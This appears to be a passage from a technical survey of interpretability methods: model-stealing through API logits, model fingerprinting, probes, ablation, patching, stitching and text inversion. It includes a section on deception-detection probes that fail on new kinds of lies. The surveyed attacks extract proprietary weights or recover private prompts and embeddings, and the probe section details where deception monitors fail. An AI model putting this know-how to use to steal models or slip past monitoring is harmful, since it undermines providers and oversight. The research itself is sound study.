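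### Results on commercial models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this reasoning on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. They also measured two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld the numbers at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed all five widths. For ada and babbage, the researchers recovered the whole final matrix, up to the change of coordinates, for less than $20.

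At the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs would raise the rank. For that to be right, about 500 outputs would have to be corrupted, and the power-of-two rule is unreliable, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. The measurement itself supports only a width of roughly 4,650 or less.

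They also suggested that the model has about 7 billion active parameters, because known models with a width of 4,096 usually have that many. This inference is even weaker, because the parameter count also depends on the number and size of the layers. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more in total.

After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block these measurements or make them more expensive. Hiding the probabilities altogether, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, may not be enough if users can still raise or lower the scores of tokens they specify. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) found that rounding in this adjustment can leak information about the final layer even when users see only the model's output tokens, and confirmed the effect on 11 models with public weights.

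*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes another defence, which is to disturb the logits in a way that spoils the estimate of rank without making the model less useful. Plain random noise protects the matrix better than it protects the width. In Khilar's tests, noise as large as the logits themselves still left a visible drop in the singular values at the true width of 64, while errors in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. A provider could also add false dimensions, as Carlini and colleagues did to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. A clean drop therefore isn't proof of the real width.

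### Telling whether a model has changed

The same constraint gives auditors a way to check which model a service is running. Every set of logits from a model lies in the space spanned by the columns of its final matrix, and two models are very unlikely to share that space. Finlayson and colleagues could match an output to the exact stage of training that produced it, without knowing the prompt. They suggest reading changes over time as follows:

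| Change between two dates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Logits and space both unchanged | No update |
| Logits changed, space unchanged | New hidden instructions, or training that left the final matrix alone |
| Space changed by a matrix of low rank | A lightweight update known as LoRA |
| Space changed more broadly | Full retraining |

A dishonest provider could measure another model's space and imitate it, but a tighter constraint on the logits is much harder to imitate. Most language models rescale the final activation to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere, and the final matrix stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that, for each of several models, the logits lay several orders of magnitude closer to the model's own ellipsoid than to any other model's.

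Calculating the ellipsoid from outputs worked for a model with a width of 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a width of 4,096 would take about 70 billion times as long. A check of this kind therefore needs both access to the final layer and a service that returns full probabilities. Even an exact ellipsoid would determine the matrix only up to a rotation, because rotating the activations and the matrix together leaves the logits unchanged.

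### Estimating size from what a model knows

Some methods infer a network's design from statistical patterns in its answers. In 2018, Oh and colleagues trained many digit classifiers with known designs, then trained another network to predict features of a classifier, such as its number of layers, from its answers. This can work without a formula linking answers to design, but its reliability depends on how closely a new classifier resembles those in the training set.

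Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates the parameter counts of language models from how many obscure facts they know. A model can't work out the year in which a little-known museum opened, so it has to store the date. Choosing among about 500 plausible years takes 9 bits, and experiments suggest that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li asks a model roughly 1,400 questions and compares its score with those of 93 models whose sizes are public, rather than adding up bits.

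When Li left out each public model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% interval for a new model extends about a factor of three either way, so an estimate of 300 billion parameters has a range of roughly 100 billion to 900 billion. Refusals can make a model look smaller than it is, and unusually heavy training on obscure facts could make it look larger. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses memorised passages instead and estimates only a minimum size.

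These estimates of parameter count need only text, while measuring the width needs logits or a way to reconstruct them. However, the estimates rely on a correlation that a new model might not fit, whereas the width measurement follows from the model's design.

### Equal answers from different networks

Rescaling and reordering are mild symmetries, because the neurons keep the same roles. A network can also gain neurons without its output changing. Adding 5 × max(0, x) − 5 × max(0, x) to any network's output, for example, adds two neurons that cancel each other. Khilar used a pair like this to widen a layer from 32 neurons to 34 with identical outputs, so even the number of neurons can't be known for certain from the outputs alone.

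Inputs may also never reach some parts of a network, which leaves the weights there free to vary. In the same toy model, the inputs varied in only eight of the 64 directions that a layer could receive. The weights for the other 56 directions, 1,792 of the layer's 2,048, could take any values, so no query could determine them.

Some theorems show when a network's outputs do determine its structure. Liu and colleagues trace this line of work to a 1994 proof by Fefferman that the outputs of a network built from smooth, S-shaped neurons determine its layout and weights, apart from trivial symmetries. But these theorems assume that a network has no redundant parts, such as the cancelling pair, and an investigator can't confirm this from the outputs.

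Networks that produce nearly the same output can be organised differently inside. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues compared two sets of networks that draw nearly identical pictures. People had bred one set over many generations by picking images they found interesting, and an ordinary training algorithm had produced the other by copying the finished images. Changing one weight in a bred network tended to alter a single meaningful feature, such as how far a skull's mouth was open, while in a trained network it tended to distort the picture in several places at once. These networks were tiny, and the idea that large models are disorganised in the same way is still a hypothesis.

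A test that trains the networks further, such as the inductive bias probe, might still reveal such differences from outside. Examining a network's internals doesn't always yield a single explanation either. Also in 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through possible explanations of small networks that compute simple logical functions. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and many ways of interpreting a single circuit.

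## Training a probe on activations and testing whether the model uses what it finds

An investigator who can read a model's activations can study them as well as its answers, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from an activation. Training a probe is easy. It is harder to show that its score reflects the target model rather than the probe itself or the input text, and harder still to show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

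### Fitting a probe

1. Define the property and label a set of inputs, varying the wording within each label.
2. Choose some layers, and the token position at which to read the activation.
3. Run the model on every input and save the activation with its label.
4. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping related items together.
5. Fit a classifier on the training set.
6. Use the validation set to choose the layer and settings, then score the chosen probe once on the test set.
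7. Compare that score with several baselines: always guessing the most common label, the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, a classifier that sees only the input text, and the same probe trained on arbitrary labels.

The standard classifier is logistic regression, which gives the probability of the property as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each of its entries, b is a constant, and w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. If h is (1, 0.5), w is (2, −1) and b is −0.5, then w·h + b is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability is 73%. This is called a linear probe because it uses a weighted sum, and w is its direction. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, so a probe trained on few examples can fit almost any training labels, and only its score on new examples is informative.

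A probe's accuracy depends a lot on which layer and token position the activations come from. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict which answer Llama-3.1-8B would give after writing out its reasoning, using activations from before it had written anything. Early layers worked poorly, and whether middle or late layers worked best depended on the dataset. They compared token positions in one dataset, where tokens from the first quarter of the question gave near-random predictions and accuracy jumped at the last few tokens. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train a probe.

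Step 4 is easy to get wrong. If "Paris is in France" is in the training set and "Paris is not in France" is in the test set, a probe can rely on what it memorised about Paris and France. This can even push its score below chance. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a text classifier on statements about cities and tested it on the same statements with "not" inserted. It scored 35%, probably because it had memorised city-country pairs whose labels were now reversed.

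### Arbitrary labels as a control

A long-standing objection to probes is that they may learn the task themselves. An investigator can check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. In an invented example, a probe that sorts words into nouns and verbs is right 97% of the time. The investigator flips a coin once for each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" is always heads, "table" always tails and "eat" always heads, and trains a second probe to predict the flips. It scores 92%. Grammar can't predict a coin flip, so the second probe must have recognised each word from its activation and memorised its label. The first probe could have reached most of its 97% the same way, by memorising each word's usual part of speech. If the second probe had scored 60%, memorising would be a poor explanation for the first probe's accuracy.

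Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this test. They call the arbitrary labelling a control task, and the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Their real figures resemble the invented ones. They probed ELMo, an early language network, for 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
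| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy over the linear one but lost most of the selectivity. Shrinking its hidden layer restored much of the selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity at the time, did not reliably help.

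Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because the word is easier to recognise there.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have scored highly by memorising, but not that it did. An investigator can check by testing the probe on words that were missing from the training set, or on words like "run" that can be either a noun or a verb.

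*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another objection, that activations may contain the information needed to predict arbitrary labels. An activation that identifies a word also determines the word's arbitrary label, so a control score depends partly on the activations and partly on the probe. The paper uses this to explain why its own probe, which works by prompting a language model, was the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests suggested the opposite. The probe scored 74.5% on arbitrary labels, 19.8 points below its score on parts of speech.

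A control is most useful when it still lets the probe use the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right result when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

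### Counting bits

Another way to tell a real pattern from a memorised one is to measure how quickly the probe learns it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain after every block. The total length is

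L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers every later label, with p(label) the probability that the latest probe gave it.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. Encoding the first block takes 100 bits. If the pattern is simple, the probe may give each correct label a probability of 90% after 100 examples. Each later label then takes 0.15 bits, and the total is about 237. If the probe has to memorise, it may still do no better than chance in the second block, at 1 bit per label, and reach 90% only in the third. The total is then 576 bits, although the final probe is just as good.

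Voita and Titov's probe on ELMo's first layer predicted parts of speech with 97.5% accuracy and arbitrary labels with 91.9%. The code lengths differed much more, at 96,000 bits for parts of speech and 515,000 for arbitrary labels. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code length was still greater (302,000 bits against 173,000). Code length also changed less than accuracy when the researchers varied the probe's size.

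These results bear on a long argument about how powerful a probe should be. Supporters of linear probes want to find information that is easy to access. Others favor larger probes because a network can store a property in a form no weighted sum can read, as with the digit stored as a single number. But an activation can't contain more information about a property than the input it came from, so an ideally powerful probe could at best recover what was already in the text. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that a complex enough mapping can match even an untrained network to a chosen algorithm. They recommend simple probes where possible, and extra checks when a linear probe fails and a larger one succeeds. Such a gap can also mean that the investigator has labelled the property in the wrong terms, as happened with Othello.

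### What the text alone gives away

A control task does not show whether the answer was already obvious from the input. To find out, the investigator trains a classifier on simple features of the text, such as short sequences of letters or words, using the same labels and the same split. Garg calls its score the floor and measures how much of the remaining room the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

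The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. Garg rechecked several well-known probes of Llama-2 models and set the ceiling to 1 because its true value was unknown.

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Text alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places around the world | R² | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Age of the user in a conversation | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
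| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |

For places around the world, the probe recovers 0.30 of the remaining 0.39, or 77%. For places in New York, it does no better than the spelling of the names, which often include a borough or a number. The result for users' ages is little evidence either way, because the conversations came from language models playing users of a given age and were written to reveal that age. A better test would use conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's age.

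The floor depends on which text features the investigator chooses. Better features raise it, and a large language model reading the text could raise it almost to the ceiling, making the comparison useless. The investigator should therefore choose, before seeing the probe's score, features that represent a specific rival explanation, such as that spelling alone reveals the answer.

### Removing what the probe found

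Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is decodable. One way to test use is to remove the information and let the model continue. For a single direction w, the cleaned activation is

h̃ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h·w is 4 and w·w is 2, so the formula subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1). The weighted sum is now 0 for every input, so this probe gives them all the same output. Another direction may carry the same information, so the investigator fits a new probe to the cleaned activations, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label.

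In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 entries, and measured how well BERT could still identify each word. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
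|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The model seems to use part of speech, since removing that information did far more damage than removing random directions. The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but removing it did no harm. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but that evidence is weak because the procedure removed nearly the whole activation, and random removal did almost as much damage.

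In a second control, the researchers restored the removed property by attaching its correct label to each cleaned activation and retraining the output layer. With part of speech restored, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the loss of that property can account for the damage. With grammatical relations restored, accuracy reached only 73.8%, which means the procedure had removed other information too. Both figures are slightly inflated, because in a separate check, adding the labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even with nothing removed.

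The finding about phrases is also limited to a test in which BERT could see the word it had to identify. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. As Barez and colleagues point out, a model can still perform well after a removal because it has a second copy of the information or another way to compute the answer. Linear removal can also leave traces that later layers can read.

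### Patching between matched inputs

Activation patching replaces an activation instead of deleting part of it. The investigator runs the model on two matched inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other at the same layer and position, and lets the second run continue. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" make a good pair if both have the same number of tokens. In the earlier example, the logit for "are" is 1 higher than the logit for "is" on the "keys" input. Suppose it is 1 lower on the "key" input. If patching the activation from the "keys" run into the "key" run changes this difference from −1 to 0.6, the patch has produced 1.6 of the 2 points separating the runs, or 80%.

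Copying the whole activation transfers everything that differs between the runs. To test what a probe found, the investigator transfers only the part that lies along its direction:

h̃ = h_key + ((h_keys − h_key)·w / w·w) w

A change of the same length in a random direction should have much less effect, and a patch from "The lock to the cabinet", which has a different noun but is still singular, should too. If either also makes "are" more likely, the original result may reflect a general disturbance. According to Barez and colleagues, removal tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to shift the output.

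### How an intervention can mislead

Both methods can produce activations that never occur when the model runs normally. Later layers may respond to these in ways that reveal nothing about ordinary processing, and the broken sentences produced by random masking can cause the same problem. To check for this, an investigator can compare the size of the change with the usual differences between activations and see whether unrelated outputs stay the same.

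A harder problem is that a patch can change the model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but if it increased, later layers would make "are" more likely. The model determines whether the subject is singular or plural in some other way.

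A probe with the direction (1, 1) separates the inputs perfectly, because the sum of the two entries is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars. Patching along that direction adds (1, 1) to the singular activation (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, so the model switches to "are". The model doesn't use this direction for anything, even though the probe separates the inputs and the patch changes the output.

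Two checks reveal the problem. Copying the whole plural activation, (1, 0), has no effect, and it would be strange if copying part of an activation did more than copying all of it. Patching each entry separately has no effect either. The patched activation is also abnormal, because on real inputs the first entry is never 0 and the second is never 1. The idle pathway is harder to isolate in a real model, but comparing a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole activation takes only one more run.

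### The Othello board

Researchers have run nearly all of these tests on one network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million random Othello games, written as lists of moves. This is the synthetic model that later did well on the compression test. In Othello, placing a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, so a disc may no longer belong to the player who placed it. The training data didn't show the board, but the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on games that included it.

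Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

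The researchers then tested whether the network used the board state the probe had found. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour, repeating the adjustment in each later layer because those layers partly restored the original board. For an altered board with eight legal moves, for example, they counted the mismatches between those moves and the network's top eight predictions. The adjustment reduced the average number of mismatches per board from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

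The following year, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75.0% to 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports a linear code for "mine" and "yours".

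Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t is 1. A linear probe can only add m and t with weights, so it gets at most three of the four combinations right, even if it recovers both numbers perfectly. A hidden layer can compute the product. The larger probe had itself been converting the network's encoding into the researchers' labels.

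The new labels also made the intervention simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector for that square to the activations in each layer. This cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc the same way cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

Garg later compared both kinds of probe with a text-only baseline, which recorded who had last placed a disc on each square but ignored flips. This baseline correctly labelled 80% of squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so its score was no evidence that the model represented the board. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, against 81% for the baseline. Garg also kept all positions from each game together when splitting the data into training and test sets. Li and colleagues had split positions at random, which could have put neighbouring positions from one game in different sets.

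Both sets of interventions mainly compared changed activations with unchanged ones. A random change of equal size would have been a stronger control. Still, the evidence that the network uses its record of the board is good, because a random change is unlikely to repeatedly produce the exact set of legal moves for an altered board. It would also be an odd coincidence if a pathway that is normally inactive happened to follow the rules of Othello.

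The network may use more than its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This doesn't fit the common summary, repeated in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the network first works out the board and then the legal moves. Edits to the represented board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors, so the network probably combines the board with some shortcut that works when few squares are empty.

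### Probes for truth and deception in new settings

Researchers can check an Othello probe against the board, and every game follows the same rules. A lie-detection probe, however, has to work on kinds of lie that were missing from its labelled training data. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that such probes do very well on data similar to their training data but are unreliable on other data.

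*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used way of training deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. The model is given an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a true statement presented as its own reply, and the probe learns to tell which instruction was given. Across ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies, the probe's average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, which tests whether models lie under pressure, it was 0.374. This is below chance, so the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Separate probes, each trained on part of one dataset and tested on the rest, reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The difference between honest and deceptive replies was therefore almost always decodable from the activations, but the original probe had learned a different direction.

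The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation between probes, and the choice among three layers for 2.7%. The best single wording raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The researchers made that choice after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit on what matching the probe to the type of deception would achieve.

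In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on deception in role-play and tested it on two datasets about concealing insider trading and one about deliberate underperformance. Its AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider trading datasets and 0.606 on the underperformance dataset, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for probes trained on the new settings. They then had a language model describe the main directions in which the role-play activations varied, and kept only the 19 it rated most likely to carry over. This raised the AUROC on the second insider trading dataset from 0.706 to 0.881, but on the underperformance dataset only from 0.606 to 0.662.

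Probes for factual truth can fail more severely. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect on them from the fourth layer on. When the researchers added "not" to the statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always rated false statements as truer than true ones. They may have learned to detect whether the things mentioned belong together, as Paris and France do, regardless of what the sentence says about them. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, but an investigator who compared layers only on simple statements would have had no reason to choose those layers.

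A direction that works more widely seems to exist. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one unusual type of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, but a single probe trained on all the types did well on all of them. This doesn't show that the probe would work on a type it wasn't trained on. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists other studies that found weak transfer between datasets, and one in which typos and paraphrases were enough to disrupt a probe.

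Successful transfer needs checking too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise that template. Garg's comparison of number statements and translations is more convincing because a text classifier trained in the same way did no better than chance there.

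A probe with a high AUROC in a new setting can still be an unreliable alarm, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank deceptive replies above honest ones. Suppose honest replies score below 0.3 in training and deceptive ones above 0.4, so a developer sets the cut-off at 0.35. If every score rises by 0.4 in a new setting, the AUROC is still 1, but the probe flags every honest reply. This is a practical concern, since Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play. A test of a probe as a monitor should therefore fix the cut-off beforehand and report how many honest replies the probe flags.

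## Feeding a layer into another network, or back into an input

A probe tests for one property that someone has chosen and labelled. In stitching, an investigator passes an activation to the later layers of another network and measures how well that network still does its task. Inversion works backwards from an activation to an input that would produce it.

### Joining two networks

Suppose networks A and B both classify photographs. The investigator takes the early layers of A, the sender, and the late layers of B, the receiver, and joins them with a small connector, s. Training adjusts only the connector. The score is the stitching penalty:

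penalty = min_s L(B_late(s(A_early(x)))) − L(B)

L is the error rate on test images, and min_s means that the connector s is trained to give the lowest error. If B alone is wrong on 8% of images and the stitched network on 10%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method. The receiver was AlexNet, an early image classifier with an error rate of 43% on ImageNet. One sender was also trained on ImageNet, another on photographs of places, and a third on both. The table gives the error rates of the stitched networks on ImageNet.

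| Layers taken from the sender | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Mixed sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 1 to 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 1 to 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 1 to 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 1 to 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a connector, the error rate was above 99%, because two networks store even similar features in different entries of the vector. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and the fifth is more specific to its task.

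The connector has to be flexible enough to rearrange features but too simple to learn the task. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) used a 1 × 1 convolution for image networks, which mixes the numbers at each position but not across positions. For transformers, it used a linear map on each token separately. As a control, the sender was replaced with an untrained network with random weights. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the connector wasn't learning the whole task. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes using a random sender to measure unwanted learning. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining the whole receiver can make a random sender look as good as a trained one, which would defeat the purpose of the comparison.

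In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, networks that differed only in their random starting weights had penalties of at most 3 points. Senders trained without labels had penalties of at most 5 points when joined to a receiver trained with labels. A sender trained on 25,000 images even improved a receiver trained on 10,000. The researchers took these results as evidence that good networks learn similar representations, and that more data gives a better version of the same representation.

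An investigator must also choose what to train the connector to match: the correct labels, B's own outputs, or the activation B itself would have had at that layer. Matching activations is the strictest option, and it can penalise differences that B's later layers ignore. In a related test on flipped images, Lenc and Vedaldi found that training to match activations reproduced them more accurately than training on the labels but, from the third layer on, led to more classification errors.

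### Stitches between networks that use different information

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image networks, a late layer of the sender often worked unexpectedly well when joined to a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspected that the connectors were producing activations that differed from those the receiver normally produces but happened to give the right answers.

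A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the receiver's late layers answer "0" when the first of two numbers is larger and "1" when the second is. The sender has seen only coloured squares, and its activation is (5, 5) for red and (−5, 5) for green. The connector

(x, y) → (0.5 + 0.1x, 0.5 − 0.1x)

turns red into (1, 0) and green into (0, 1). If the investigator labels red squares "0" and green squares "1", the stitched network is always right, although the sender has no information about digits. The same trick works for ten classes once the vectors have nine or more entries, because a linear connector can then send almost any ten points to any ten targets.

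Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, ran this experiment on real networks. They used a receiver trained to recognise grey handwritten digits, which was 99.0% accurate, and a sender trained to classify plain coloured images. They trained and tested the connector on the coloured images, with each colour standing for a digit, and the stitched network scored 100% at all five layers they tried.

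They then replaced the sender with random vectors, grouped into one noisy cluster per class. When they joined these vectors to an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 76%, the resulting accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest points, 97% at the third and 100% at the remaining three. They also joined a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled each 7 as an 8, which worked best in later layers.

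In these experiments the connector learned a different task from the receiver's, which Bansal and colleagues hadn't done. But Smith and colleagues found the same problem in the usual setting, where the connector learns the receiver's own task. They used digits on coloured backgrounds, with the colour always matching the digit. They successfully joined a network trained to use only colour to one trained to use only shape, and the combined network was more accurate than the receiver by itself.

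The random-sender control doesn't detect a connector that relabels classes the sender has already separated. An untrained sender fails because its activations don't separate the classes well, so the control only rules out a connector that learns the task from scratch. A cue conflict would be a better check here. Given a 3 on the background colour that belongs to 7, the stitched network will answer 3 if it follows shape and 7 if it follows colour.

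Smith and colleagues also cast doubt on whether a negative penalty means the sender's representation is better. Joining the colour network to the shape network raised accuracy above the receiver's own, but so did the reverse at some layers. Even joining the shape network to itself raised accuracy. The receiver stitched to itself is therefore a fairer baseline than the receiver alone.

One example, an ImageNet network joined to a birdsong classifier, is weaker than it sounds. The combined network beat the classifier's own 78% accuracy only when the join came just before the final layer, where the classifier contributes a single linear step. The test is therefore close to an ordinary linear probe on the ImageNet network.

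In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) accept the criticism and change the images used to train the connector. For each training photograph, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activation in the sender as the photograph does. The connector then learns to reproduce the receiver's response to the adjusted image. This image can lack anything the sender ignores. If the receiver depends on something that is missing, it will respond differently to the image than to the photograph, and the connector will learn a mapping that fails on real photographs.

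They tested this with a sender that had learned to classify images by a few coloured pixels that gave away the class. Under ordinary stitching, its deep layers appeared highly compatible with a normal classifier, whichever target the connector was trained to match. With the adjusted images, agreement soon fell to chance when the connector was trained on the receiver's responses, but stayed high when it was trained on labels, so the images still contained the information the sender used.

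This is an improvement, but a low score doesn't prove that two networks use different cues. Agreement also fell somewhat between two networks that differed only in their starting weights, so an investigator should compare the score with the score for such a pair. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true similarity.

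### From an activation back to an input

The adjusted images come from inversion by optimisation. Given an activation h and the layers f that produced it, a program looks for an input x that minimises

‖f(x) − h‖² + R(x)

where R(x) is an optional penalty on unrealistic inputs. The alternative is to train a decoder, a network that receives activations and learns to output the inputs they came from. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed photographs by optimisation in 2015, and Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder for the purpose in 2016.

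Optimisation can return an input that matches the activation but looks nothing like the original, though the differences at least show what doesn't affect the layer. A decoder returns something plausible, but some of the detail may come from its training rather than the activation. For example, if an activation recorded only that a text named a French city, a decoder might write "Paris" and often be right.

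Text is harder to search than images because tokens can't change by tiny amounts. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs text from embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole passage and that search systems often store. The program guesses a text, runs it through the embedding model, and repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing its vector with the target. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly and some information from texts of up to 128 tokens. It needed only black-box access to the embedding model. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) later applied this kind of attack to commercial models.

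*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes SIPIT, a method for recovering the exact prompt from a language model's activations. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can work through the prompt one token at a time. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token and moves on to the second. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, it needs at most a million attempts (20 × 50,000). By trying promising tokens first, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested on GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each.

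SIPIT needs the activations from every position in a layer. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last position alone to future work, although some later papers describe SIPIT as if it already did this. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used optimisation on GPT-2's last layer to recover 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. Letting the program consider more candidate tokens raised this to 97.5%, so most of its errors had been near misses.

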